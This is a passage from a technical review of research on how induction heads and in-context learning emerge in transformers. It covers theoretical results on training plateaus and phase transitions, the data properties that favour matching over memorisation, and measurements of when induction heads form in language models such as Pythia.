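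*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains why training slows down near such partial solutions. When a model has reached the bigram solution on a trigram task, its second layer attends only to positions that follow a copy of the last token, and the head that should copy the token two positions back is switched off. A small change to the active weights can then alter the prediction only in ways that depend on the last token and the chain. The bigram estimate is already the best prediction of that kind, so no such change lowers the loss to first order.

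The unused head can't easily start learning either, because its output and the second-layer weights applied to that output are both zero. This is the same situation as the two-weight example when both weights start at zero.

Varre and colleagues prove that the gradient at these solutions, which they call near-stationary points, approaches zero as the sequence length and the scale of the attention scores go to infinity. The result describes the loss around a solution, so it doesn't establish whether training must pass through that solution or how long it would stay there.

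One experiment consistent with this account used five symbols, 32-token sequences and two first-layer heads. Both heads began by spreading their attention evenly. On the next plateau both attended to the preceding token, and finally one of them moved to the token two back. In the stage-wise proof of *Unveiling Induction Heads*, each head starts out favouring a different position, which removes the plateau where both heads attend to the same token.

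### A jump in the amount of data

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a sudden change that occurs as the number of training sequences, $P$, increases, rather than over training time. Each point on the paper's curves is a separate model trained on a different amount of data, so a jump means that a model trained on slightly more sequences ends up with a very different attention pattern.

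The task isolates what a previous-token head does. A single attention layer receives a sequence of $L$ random tokens and must output, at each position, the token before it. Lavie and colleagues start with a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution over weights that makes large weights unlikely, and calculate which attention pattern is most probable given the training data. A pattern has to improve the predictions enough to offset the size of the weights it needs, and the improvement counts for more as $P$ grows.

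In physics, an order parameter is a number that indicates which state a material is in, such as the magnetisation of a piece of iron. Lavie and colleagues describe the whole attention matrix with two of them:

$$G=c_1\,\frac{\mathbf 1}{L}+c_G\,\frac{G^*}{\sqrt L}.$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a matrix of ones, and $G^*$ is 1 where a position attends to the previous position and 0 elsewhere. So $c_1$ measures even attention and $c_G$ copying.

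In linear attention, which has no softmax, both numbers can be zero. Close to zero, a pattern's benefit and its penalty under the prior both grow with the square of its size. With little data the penalty is larger, so the best value is exactly zero. Once the benefit exceeds the penalty, the best value moves away from zero continuously, which physicists call a second-order transition. In the experiments, $c_1$ moved away from zero somewhere between 20 and 100 training sequences, and the model began to attend evenly to all tokens. Copying then gradually replaced even attention, and was just visible at 300 sequences and sharp at 800.

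Softmax makes the attention shares add up to one, so attention is even by default and only the amount of copying can vary. However, the prior applies to the scores before the softmax, so in long sequences the benefit of a small amount of copying does not outweigh the prior's penalty.

With 1,000 tokens and no noise, equal scores give each token 0.1% of the attention. Doubling the preceding token's share to 0.2% requires a score 0.69 above the others, and the token then accounts for only 0.4% of the variance in the head's output. Raising its share to 5% requires a lead of 3.96, and the token then accounts for 73% of the variance. The penalty grows with the square of the lead, so the larger lead incurs about 33 times the penalty but increases the token's share of the variance by about 245 times as much.

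The best pattern is therefore either nearly even attention or strong copying, and patterns in between are worse than both. At about 300 training sequences, the best pattern jumped from the first to the second, a first-order transition like water boiling. The threshold grows roughly as $L\ln^2 L$. For linear attention, copying begins at about $L^{3/2}V^{1/2}$ sequences, where $V$ is the number of symbols.

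Networks trained with Adam agreed closely with these predictions. With softmax attention, every run reached the predicted solution. With linear attention, some runs got stuck at other solutions, and the reported results exclude them. Lavie and colleagues conclude that copying in softmax models appears without warning at the threshold. This applies only to measurements of a model below the threshold, because their formula predicts the threshold from the sequence length, the number of symbols and the scales of the weights and noise.

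The theory predicts little about how a single training run proceeds. For linear attention, Lavie and colleagues plotted training paths in terms of the two order parameters, and the paths didn't follow the slope of the theoretical landscape. A jump in $P$ is thus compatible with a smooth change over training time. When a model sees each text only once, data and training time increase together, so their effects are hard to separate. A special batch of examples is unlikely to be the trigger, because *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the most influential examples for induction heads in a language model were spread evenly over training, although the heads appeared abruptly.

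### Which part forms first

| Account | Order | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues | Output, match, attention to the preceding token | All three train together from zero |
| Bietti and colleagues | Output, match, attention to the preceding token | One gradient step on each matrix in turn |
| Edelman and colleagues | Match, attention to the preceding token | Simplified model with a fixed output |
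| Nichani and colleagues | Attention to the preceding token, match | The schedule trains the first layer first |
| Varre and colleagues | Attention to the preceding token, attention to the token two back | Two heads in the same layer |
| Lavie and colleagues | Even attention, copying | First layer only, as data increases |

In the first three accounts, the circuit forms from the output backwards. The early layer affects the loss only through the later parts, so its gradient stays small until those parts work.

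Nichani and colleagues' order doesn't contradict this, because their model starts with the later parts partly in place. A training schedule can also hide what happens when all the weights train at once. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) points out that freezing some of the weights hides interactions between heads.

In the models of Gonon and colleagues, previous-token and induction heads appeared together. This doesn't necessarily contradict the proofs, because the comparison used attention patterns, while the proofs track weights. The second layer can have most of the weights it needs for matching and still attend to the wrong places, because the first layer isn't yet supplying usable copies. When the copies improve, both attention patterns sharpen at the same time. Edelman and colleagues note this dependence between the layers, and they found less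 clear evidence in transformers than in their simplified model that the second layer starts learning first.

Interaction between parts may not be the only source of abruptness. Lavie and colleagues find a jump in a single attention layer, with no second layer for it to depend on, whereas individual parts learned smoothly in Singh and colleagues' experiments. But the jump occurs as the amount of data changes, while Singh and colleagues measured learning over training time. They also isolated the match and the copying of labels, but not the first layer, which Lavie and colleagues analyse.

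## Which training data lead to matching and which to a shortcut

A model can lower its training loss without matching if a simpler rule gives the same answers. It can copy from a fixed position, or it can memorise which token usually follows which. Suppose that every training prompt resembles the first one below, with the last "Anna" as the query token, the answer in fourth place and "Oslo" after the earlier "Anna":

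| Prompt | Successor match | Copy the fourth token | Memorise "Anna Oslo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Lima Anna Oslo Cairo Quito Anna | Oslo | Oslo | Oslo |
| Rome Anna Oslo Lima Cairo Quito Anna | Oslo | Lima | Oslo |
| Rome Lima Anna Cairo Oslo Quito Anna | Cairo | Cairo | Oslo |

All three rules fit the first prompt, so the training loss doesn't distinguish between them. The position rule fails on the second prompt, and the memorised pair fails on the third. Which rule a model learns depends on how strongly and how quickly the training data reinforce each one.

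### When the position gives the answer away

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves when training leads to the position rule and when it leads to matching. Each training prompt consists of $\ell$ random tokens, a trigger token, the answer, another $\ell$ random tokens and the same trigger. The model must then repeat the answer, which is always at position $\ell+2$, the middle of the prompt's $T=2\ell+3$ tokens. The length $\ell$ has probability $q_\ell$, and there are $N_{\text{trg}}$ possible triggers. In the test prompts, the two stretches of random tokens can differ in length, so the position rule no longer works.

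The model has a single attention layer. Its input at each position already contains the preceding token, so it doesn't need a previous-token head. The value matrix and the merged query-key matrix both start at zero. Training takes one large gradient step on the value matrix and then one on the query-key matrix.

While attention is still spread evenly, the first step links tokens in the context to predictions of the same tokens, much as in the analysis by Bietti and colleagues. The second step raises the score of the position that holds the answer, which is distinguished by its place in the prompt and by the trigger just before it. This step therefore stores two associations, along with terms that mix them. One links the final position to the halfway position, and the other links the trigger, as the query token, to any position that follows the same trigger, which is a successor match.

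Prompts of different lengths reinforce different position links, but they all reinforce the match. Each prompt's contribution is proportional to $1/T$, the share of attention that a token gets at the start. The strongest position link therefore has a size of about $\max_\ell q_\ell/\ell$, while the match collects $\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell$ and divides it among the triggers. The outcome depends on what Kawata and colleagues call the max-sum ratio:

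$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

Their theorem for infinite data gives two thresholds for $R$, both of order $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. The trained model answers correctly for every pair of lengths that fits in its context if $R$ is below the lower threshold, and it fails on some test prompts if $R$ is above the upper one. A second theorem covers finite data, but the number of training prompts it requires grows as the fifth power of the vocabulary size.

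If $\ell$ is always 3, $R$ is 1. If $\ell$ is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8, $R$ falls to 0.27. For 10 to 15 it is 0.20, so longer prompts help even when the range is no wider. Suppose there are ten triggers and the threshold is exactly 1/10. Equally likely lengths starting at 1 would have to extend to 12,367 to meet it, whereas lengths starting at 10 need only extend to 26. If computation grows with the square of the length, the distribution that meets the threshold with the least computation uses only lengths 1 to 10, each with probability proportional to its length.

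Kawata and colleagues' experiments show the same trend. With two triggers and $\ell$ fixed at 3, the trained query-key matrix strongly linked position 9 to position 5, whereas with lengths from 3 to 8, token matching was stronger. When models failed, they often output the token halfway through the prompt or the one at the earliest answer position seen in training. A three-layer transformer with all its weights trained together also did better on the test prompts when training lengths were more varied, although the change was less sharp. The benefit of varied lengths therefore doesn't seem to depend on the two-step training, but the exact threshold may.

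The theorem doesn't show whether further training would change the result. The learned match is also limited to triggers used in training, as Huang and colleagues' same-token match is limited to the token types it was trained on.

### When the model can memorise the labels

Earlier experiments tested whether transformers learn to match or to memorise. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) trained 12-layer transformers on Omniglot's handwritten characters. Each prompt showed eight images with their labels, then a query image. Every character class kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorise the label or find it in the prompt.

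In "bursty" prompts, the query's class appeared three times in the context. A second class also appeared three times so that the model couldn't rely on copying the most common label. The remaining prompts contained random images and rarely included the query's class. Chan and colleagues tested in-context learning on new characters with random labels, and they tested memorisation on familiar characters absent from the context.

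Increasing the share of bursty prompts improved in-context learning and weakened memorisation. So did raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images. Giving each class several possible labels or more varied images also favoured in-context learning. Recurrent networks of the same size never got above chance on the in-context test.

Most models could memorise classes or learn new ones from the context, but not do both well. Models memorised the ten most common classes and still learned new ones from the context when each class's frequency in the training data was proportional to one divided by its rank, roughly as for words in many languages. With a much stronger skew they lost in-context learning, and when all classes were equally common they didn't memorise them.

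More classes favour matching here, but more triggers hinder it in Kawata and colleagues' theorem, because the shortcuts differ. The shortcut here is memorisation, which requires the model to store every class. In the theorem it is a position rule, which works for any trigger, so extra triggers only divide the training signal for matching. More varied data therefore helps matching only if it weakens the shortcut more than it weakens matching.

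Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced the main effects using random vectors instead of images and a two-layer attention network followed by a classifier. An induction head with only two trainable numbers, plus the classifier, responded to the data in the same ways. But Reddy's network ended up memorising whenever some prompts weren't bursty, because matching can't solve those prompts and memorisation therefore gives a lower final loss. Chan and colleagues found strong in-context learning with 90% bursty prompts, so the outcome must also depend on the model or the length of training.

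Musat and colleagues prove some of these effects for a two-layer attention model that has already memorised the common associations. Let $f_r$ be the fraction of queries that are rare tokens, which the model can't memorise, and $f_v$ the fraction of common queries whose continuation differs from the usual one. Memorisation then multiplies the gradient of the matching circuit by

$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v ,$$

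which is the fraction of prompts that memorisation gets wrong. If 10% of queries are rare and 5% of common ones have an unusual continuation, the matching circuit learns from only 14.5% of the gradient it would otherwise receive. A second theorem says that if the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in a long prompt, the gradient is $b$ times as large.

These theorems support the effects of rare classes, changing labels and burstiness. They assume orthonormal embeddings, fixed value matrices and gradients averaged over all possible data. They compare gradients at given weights but don't prove which weights training ends with. The evidence on varied images and on the balance under skewed frequencies is experimental.

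*Contrast Matters* (2026) extends the idea of burstiness to real language tasks, where examples can be more or less related to the query. It finds that in these tasks the context needs contrasting examples as well as repetition, because otherwise the model can copy labels from the context indiscriminately.

### A race or a lack of room

A model might learn matching because it lacks the capacity to memorise more items, or because matching forms before memorisation is complete. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, compared these explanations in a one-layer transformer that can make a same-token match. The training set contained $K$ items, each with a fixed label of $+1$ or $-1$, and each prompt showed 100 of them. The model memorised when $K$ was far below 10,000 and matched when $K$ was far above it. Near this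 threshold, some random seeds led to memorisation and others to matching, and runs rarely ended in between.

In their reduced model, a feedforward network memorises labels and an attention head matches, and the prediction adds the two outputs. Let $\beta$ be the match score, $w$ the head's output weight and $N$ the number of examples in the prompt. While attention is still spread out,

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta},\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,(e^{\beta}-c_2w).$$

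Here $c_2$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $c_1$ is the average probability that the memorising network gives to the wrong label. At the start, $c_1$ is near 0.5. Once the network gives the right label a probability of 0.99, $c_1$ is 0.01, and the match grows 50 times more slowly than it would have at the start from the same weights. If memorisation never becomes perfect, the match eventually forms, so in this model the number of items matters mainly because having more items slows memorisation.

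The mix of labels in each prompt can also affect whether the model learns to match. The query is one of the items in the prompt, so if the prompt contains more $+1$ labels, the answer is slightly more likely to be $+1$. This makes even an untrained head slightly useful and pushes $w$ in the right direction. When the prompt contains exactly equal numbers of the two labels, this push disappears, and training can end without the model learning to match. Reddy found a similar effect. Normally a model can improve by guessing among the eight labels in the prompt instead of all 32. When every prompt contained all the possible labels, the model could not take this intermediate step, and only two of six runs learned to match.

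Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, find that speed and capacity each set a threshold. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ fixed Markov chains with ten symbols. A model can either count transitions with an induction head or identify which of the $K$ chains produced the sequence and use probabilities stored in its weights. The second strategy needs less context and gives a lower training loss, but only the first works on new chains.

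Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them without forming an induction head. Slowing the growth of attention to the preceding symbol roughly doubled this threshold, and telling the model which chain it was seeing raised it tenfold. Slowing attention growth moved the threshold without changing the architecture, which is strong evidence that the outcome depends on whether memorisation or the induction head develops first.

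Above 94 chains, an induction head formed abruptly, but with enough training the memorising strategy replaced it. The replacement took longer with more chains, and extrapolation from a fitted curve suggests that it would never happen above about 7,000. A different measurement put this limit at about 5,000. The limit probably reflects capacity, because in a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the feedforward network that retrieves the probabilities lowered it by a factor of ten.

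Varied training data also don't guarantee that a model learns token matching. When Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to attend evenly, a sufficiently wide model could still learn to predict new chains. It averaged information about neighbouring pairs over the whole sequence and used a feedforward layer to extract the probabilities.

### Whether matching lasts

Chan and colleagues had noticed that some models lost in-context learning as training continued. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on 12,800 character classes with fixed labels. Each prompt contained two labelled images followed by a query image from one of the two classes.

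Swapping the two labels in a test prompt shows whether the model is matching or memorising. A matching model gives the label now next to the matching image, while a memorising model gives the label from training. The model mostly matched at first, used both strategies between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and after that always gave the training label.

The final strategy combined memorisation with copying from the prompt. When the correct label was in the prompt but next to the wrong image, the model predicted it 98.7% of the time. When the label was missing, the model did barely better than chance. The second-layer heads, which had earlier completed the match, were now part of a memorising circuit. They still attended to a label and copied it, and their weights had changed little since the matching phase. The first-layer heads had switched from attending to the preceding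 token to attending to their own position, so the labels no longer carried copies of the images beside them.

The hybrid also helped matching to form. When Singh and colleagues assigned new labels in every prompt, so that only matching worked, training plateaued. It succeeded quickly once they supplied second-layer weights from a model that had learned the hybrid. Such help isn't always necessary. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues also reassigned labels in every prompt, and all four of their designs reached almost 100% accuracy within a million steps.

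Singh and colleagues describe the competition with a toy model whose loss has roughly the form

$$(L_{\text{match}}+\mu)\,L_{\text{hybrid}}+\text{a penalty for using both}.$$

The number $\mu$ represents the error that remains even when matching works as well as it can. If $\mu$ is positive, the slower hybrid eventually replaces matching because it can bring the loss to zero. If $\mu$ is zero, matching can bring the loss to zero first and remain in use. In the original task, matching has to recognise two different drawings as the same character, which plausibly leaves some error.

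To remove that disadvantage, they made the matching image in the prompt identical to the query image. Matching then lasted to the end of training, and a 12-layer model also showed no sign of losing it. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that varied images favour in-context learning, because each class still had 20 drawings, which makes memorisation harder.

No theorem here guarantees that matching lasts, and it may fade for more than one reason. In Nguyen and Reddy's transformer, matching faded only when they penalised large attention weights more heavily than large weights in the memorising network. In Reddy's earlier simulations, it did not fade. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reviews another explanation, in which matching is at first more accurate for rare classes, but memorisation becomes more accurate once the model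 has seen enough examples of them.

The model's design matters too. When Kapl and colleagues trained models with fixed labels and the query's class always in the prompt, in-context accuracy rose early and then declined. A model that applied the same four layers three times and one that grew from four layers to 12 during training both kept more of that accuracy, and memorised less, than an ordinary 12-layer model. The grown model's results were close to those of an ordinary four-layer model, so its advantage may come from starting out shallow.

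## When induction heads appear in language models

The theorems concern models with a few heads and a single task. A large language model can have more than a thousand heads, so researchers first have to identify the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues devised the usual tests in 2022 and used them to give the first detailed account of when these heads form.

### How to find an induction head

Olsson and colleagues test heads on a sequence of 25 random tokens, repeated four times, that leaves out the most and least common tokens. Associations learned in training don't help here, so a head can predict the repeats only by finding earlier copies. The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that a head gives to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. A head that always puts all its attention there scores 1. The copying score, also measured on random tokens,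 runs from −1 to 1 and shows how strongly the head's output favours the token it attends to over other tokens.

An induction head scores high on both scores. The scores vary continuously, so the cut-off is arbitrary to some degree, although some heads score far above chance. A third score, for previous-token heads, is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the preceding token in ordinary text.

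These scores describe a head's behaviour but not how much the model's predictions depend on it. To measure that dependence, Olsson and colleagues used ablation, setting a head's output to zero and measuring how the predictions changed. In their main version, they ran the intact model and recorded where every head attended, then ran it again without the chosen head's output while forcing all the other heads to attend where they had before. This isolates what an induction head contributes by copying, but it understates the importance of a previous-token head, because the induction head that depends on it still attends to the right places.

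### An early jump in 34 models

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, with one run per model. Most had one to six layers, and six larger ones ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In every standard model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, early in training. Olsson and colleagues report that this happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, though elsewhere they give about 1 to 3 billion for the small models. Standard one-layer models never formed induction heads.

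In the same window, the models became much better at using long contexts. Olsson and colleagues measure this as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then hardly changed. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

The loss curve also had a small bump, where the loss fell more steeply than just before or after. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which had occurred earlier in the text. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs". A successor match would produce this mistake.

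The theorems and toy experiments also suggest a sudden change, but they agree with language models only qualitatively. In a synthetic task such as Gaussian Match-and-Copy, nearly all of the improvement depends on the match, so the loss stays flat and then drops sharply. In ordinary text, many predictions don't depend on a match, and the model keeps improving at those before it learns to match.

The evidence that the change is sudden is also much better for the small models, which had 200 snapshots each. The six larger models had only 14 or 15, each taken after about twice as many training steps as the one before. Most of these models had snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, with only one between 2.5 and 5 billion, so a change spread over a billion tokens could look just as sudden as a much faster one.

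### Supplying the preceding token

Induction heads and better use of context could appear together because both depend on something else, such as the model learning to combine heads from different layers. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key vector at position $j$ with the one before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

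Here $\alpha$ is a trainable number for each head, and $\sigma$ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. In "Anna Oslo", the key at "Oslo" can contain the key from "Anna", so a later "Anna" can attend to "Oslo" without a previous-token head.

With these "smeared keys", one-layer models learned to use long contexts, and two-layer models did so earlier than ordinary two-layer models. This agrees with the theory that a small one-layer model is limited by lacking a copy of the preceding token. It also resembles the result of Singh and colleagues, who shortened the delay by supplying a perfect first layer. The change was still abrupt in the one-layer model, but this is consistent with the idea that interacting parts cause the abruptness, because the model still had to learn the mixing fraction, the match and the copying together.

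The three kinds of evidence differ in strength:

| Evidence | Models | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and better use of context appear together | All standard models with more than one layer | Correlational |
| Smeared keys make both appear earlier, or appear at all | One and two layers | Causal for the architecture, indirect for the heads |
| Removing induction heads weakens the use of context | Small models only | Causal for the heads |

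Olsson and colleagues didn't run ablations on the six larger models, so the evidence for those models is mainly correlational. Ablation also tests what a head does once it exists, so it can't show why the head formed when it did.

### A formula for the emergence point

Singh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that relatively little was known about how induction heads emerge. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) looked for a formula that predicts when they appear from the training settings. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the context length $C$ from 4 to 2,048 tokens and the batch size $B$, the number of sequences per training step, from 4 to 512. They also included six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family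 that has public snapshots from early in training.

For each model, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head and fitted three straight lines to the curve. The emergence point is where the first, nearly flat line meets the steep one. Contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens produced no induction heads. For the remaining 35 models, the number of training steps before emergence was approximately

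$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}} .$$

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of training steps before induction heads appear by 23%, and doubling the context length reduces it by 35%. However, each step then processes twice as many tokens, so the number of tokens needed rises by 55% and 30%, respectively. The number of parameters made no detectable difference, although the uncertainty allows for a change of up to about a third when a model is ten times larger.

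Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This makes the formula look better than it is, because both numbers include the factor $BC$, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million. For models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in steps. Six settings, each trained with three random seeds, show where it misses:

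| Batch size | Context length | Observed steps | Predicted steps | Observed tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 |

The number of steps levels off sooner than the formula implies. Lengthening the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced it by 11% instead of the predicted 35%, and raising the batch size from 128 to 512 reduced it by 16% instead of 40%.

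The formula also fails for the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which had contexts of 8,192 tokens and trained on about a million tokens, or about 128 sequences, per step. It predicts that induction heads emerge at about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the reported 1 to 3 billion. This may be partly because the context length is outside the fitted range. The learning rate may also matter, since it rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, compared with the first 10 million or so in the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained.

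### Batch size and context length in the theorems

Batch size doesn't appear in the theorems because they use the population loss, which corresponds to an infinitely large batch. We would therefore expect the levelling-off in the table. Once a batch is large enough to estimate the gradient well, making it larger should hardly change the number of steps. Aoyama and colleagues suggest much the same explanation.

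Theory and measurement seem to conflict on the effect of context length. Muşat and colleagues prove that the time until the match emerges grows with the square of the number of pairs in the prompt, but the language models needed fewer steps with longer contexts. This is probably because the tasks differ. The theorem's prompt has one query and one match, so a longer list only adds distractors. In ordinary text, the model must predict at every position, and a longer context adds repeated pairs as well as distractors.

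Zucchet and colleagues found the opposite effect in a synthetic recall task, where longer contexts delayed emergence. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that distractors also become the main influence in language models once the context is long enough. Some of their models with very long contexts did form induction heads later, but they couldn't establish the cause.

None of these measurements tests a theorem's rate on natural text. To test the quadratic rate, researchers would have to add distractors while keeping the number of tokens per step and the number of repeated pairs the same.

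### How often and how reliably pairs repeat

Aoyama and colleagues also varied repetition separately from context length. They selected 64-token passages of real text so that a chosen percentage contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition produced stronger induction heads and a steeper rise in their scores, but had no clear effect on when the heads emerged. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction head emerged.

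They then generated sequences from the statistics of English token pairs while controlling two quantities. Frequency is the fraction of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the 60 models they trained, reliability mattered more. Induction heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped, although repeated pairs make up 9% of tokens in both cases. The fitted boundary between success and failure is

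$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

At a frequency of 10%, the required reliability is 37%, and at 50% it is 20%.

In the theorems, learning also depends on how informative earlier tokens are, but a weak signal mainly slows it down. The formula instead describes a boundary below which no induction head forms. Every model stopped training after a billion tokens, so some of those below the boundary may just have needed more training.

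The boundary doesn't hold for natural text. In 64-token passages of the web text, about 17% of tokens are repeats, and only 7% of those are followed by the same token as before. The formula would require a reliability of more than 20%, yet models trained on such passages did form induction heads. This is plausibly because reliability in real text varies between tokens. The same surname reliably follows a given first name, while almost anything can follow "the". The generated sequences had the same target reliability for every token, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether that is realistic.

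A third experiment, with fully artificial sequences, suggests that other properties of language help when repetition is scarce. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when the data had both a few very common tokens among mostly rare ones and categories of tokens with similar continuations. With much more repetition, neither property was necessary.

### Tracing the heads to training samples

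*Mechanistic Data Attribution* presents a method for finding the samples in an ordinary training set that contributed most to a particular head. The method estimates how much the head's copying would change if one sample counted slightly more. The researchers applied it to Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models after removing or duplicating the most influential samples, which made up at most about 10% of those analysed.

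Removing these samples delayed or weakened the rise of the induction head, and duplicating them sped it up. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. This is causal evidence that the data affect how fast the head forms, but the scores eventually reached similar levels in all versions.

The most influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, database entries and a meaningless string repeated over and over. Artificial text with the same kinds of pattern raised the four models' induction scores by 10% to 16% over the baseline at the end of the measured interval. This agrees with Musat and colleagues' theorem that repeating the relevant pair increases the gradient, but the experiment didn't test whether the increase is proportional to the number of repeats.

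The influential samples were spread evenly over the steps the researchers analysed. For the 14-million-parameter model, these were steps 1,000 to 1,999, or about 2.1 to 4.2 billion tokens. The researchers replaced influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the head was forming, with influential samples from earlier or later in the analysed range. All the replacements worked better than random samples. When they instead masked a random 95% of the samples in those hundred steps, so that the model couldn't learn from them, the induction score still rose.

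The masking result is less surprising given Pythia's batch size. Each batch contains 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the remaining 5% is still about 105,000 tokens per step. Some of Aoyama and colleagues' models formed induction heads with batches of 16,000 tokens or fewer.

The theorems would lead us to expect the even spread, since they explain the sudden rise by interacting parts rather than a change in the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* instead describes training signal accumulating steadily until it reaches a threshold. Both accounts predict a sudden rise without a special batch of data, so this experiment can't distinguish between them.

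### Which head forms first

The same experiments give some information about the order of the two heads. The researchers chose a range of steps for each head to cover its rise from a background level to a working level:

| Parameters | Previous-token head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | Layer 2, steps 0–1,199 | Layer 3, steps 1,000–1,999 |
| 31 million | Layer 3, steps 0–1,099 | Layer 4, steps 0–1,199 |
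| 70 million | Layer 3, steps 0–899 | Layer 4, steps 0–999 |
| 160 million | Layer 4, steps 0–699 | Layer 5, steps 0–799 |

In all four models, the previous-token head is in the layer directly before the induction head, as in the theoretical two-layer circuit.

The ranges for induction heads end sooner in larger models, but this need not contradict the finding that size has no effect on timing. Aoyama and colleagues date the start of the rise, whereas these ranges are meant to include its end. However, the rise also started late in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters. It began at around step 1,000, whereas the formula predicts emergence after about 390 steps for any Pythia model. That model is smaller than any used to fit the formula, so the effect of size may disappear only above some minimum.

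In all four models, the range for the previous-token head ends first, by 800 steps in the smallest model and 100 in the others. This is weak evidence about order, because the ranges are in round hundreds and most begin at step 0, so it is unclear when the rise starts. The ranges also can't be used to test Muşat and colleagues' theorem, in which attention to the preceding token emerges last, because the theorem concerns weights and the ranges are based on attention patterns.

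Olsson and colleagues calculated a score from the weights of their small models, based on how strongly a later head's weights favour equal tokens, but they scaled it by how closely earlier heads attend to the preceding token. The score therefore stays low until those earlier heads have formed. A direct test of the predicted order would have to track the later head's matching weights without that scaling.

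## What induction heads match and how much in-context learning they explain

The standard test for induction heads repeats a sequence of random tokens, so a head can pass it by matching identical tokens, as heads do in most of the theorems. Real text also contains words split into several tokens, different forms of the same word, and synonyms. Some heads in trained models handle these too, though experiments show more about what these heads copy than about how they find it.

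### Tokens and whole words

Some models split the word "waxwing" into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy such a word as a unit. Their prompt contained random tokens, the word, and the same random tokens again. They took one head's output at the last of these tokens, where "w" comes next, inserted it into a prompt with an unrelated first half, and measured the probability of "ax" one token later. A head that copies only "w" should hardly change that probability.

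In four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, they found heads that did raise it, which they call concept induction heads. These heads tend to attend to the end of the word, while token induction heads attend to the next token. Few heads ranked near the top for both jobs. To see what each group does, Feucht and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with averages. The results for Llama-2-7b were:

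| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Copy English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translate words, give synonyms or antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |

Two of the other models behaved similarly, but removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b gave less clear results. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it should have copied word for word.

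The concept heads' outputs also work across languages. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, the model often translated the Spanish word into Chinese.

This is good evidence for copying by meaning, but weaker evidence for matching by meaning. In the "waxwing" test, the random tokens before the word are identical in both halves, so an exact match is enough to find it. Translating a list is harder to do by exact matching, because the previous word is in a different language each time, but a model could keep its place by counting the items instead.

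### Categories and relations

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested a looser kind of match, between words of the same category. In one task, a fruit followed by an animal was labeled "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was labeled "Bar". If the query was "mango shark", the examples could not include "mango monkey". In Llama-3-8B, a head with a high prefix-matching score attended from "grape" to words that had followed other fruits, which is an approximate successor match. They saw this in several heads, but only by inspecting attention patterns.

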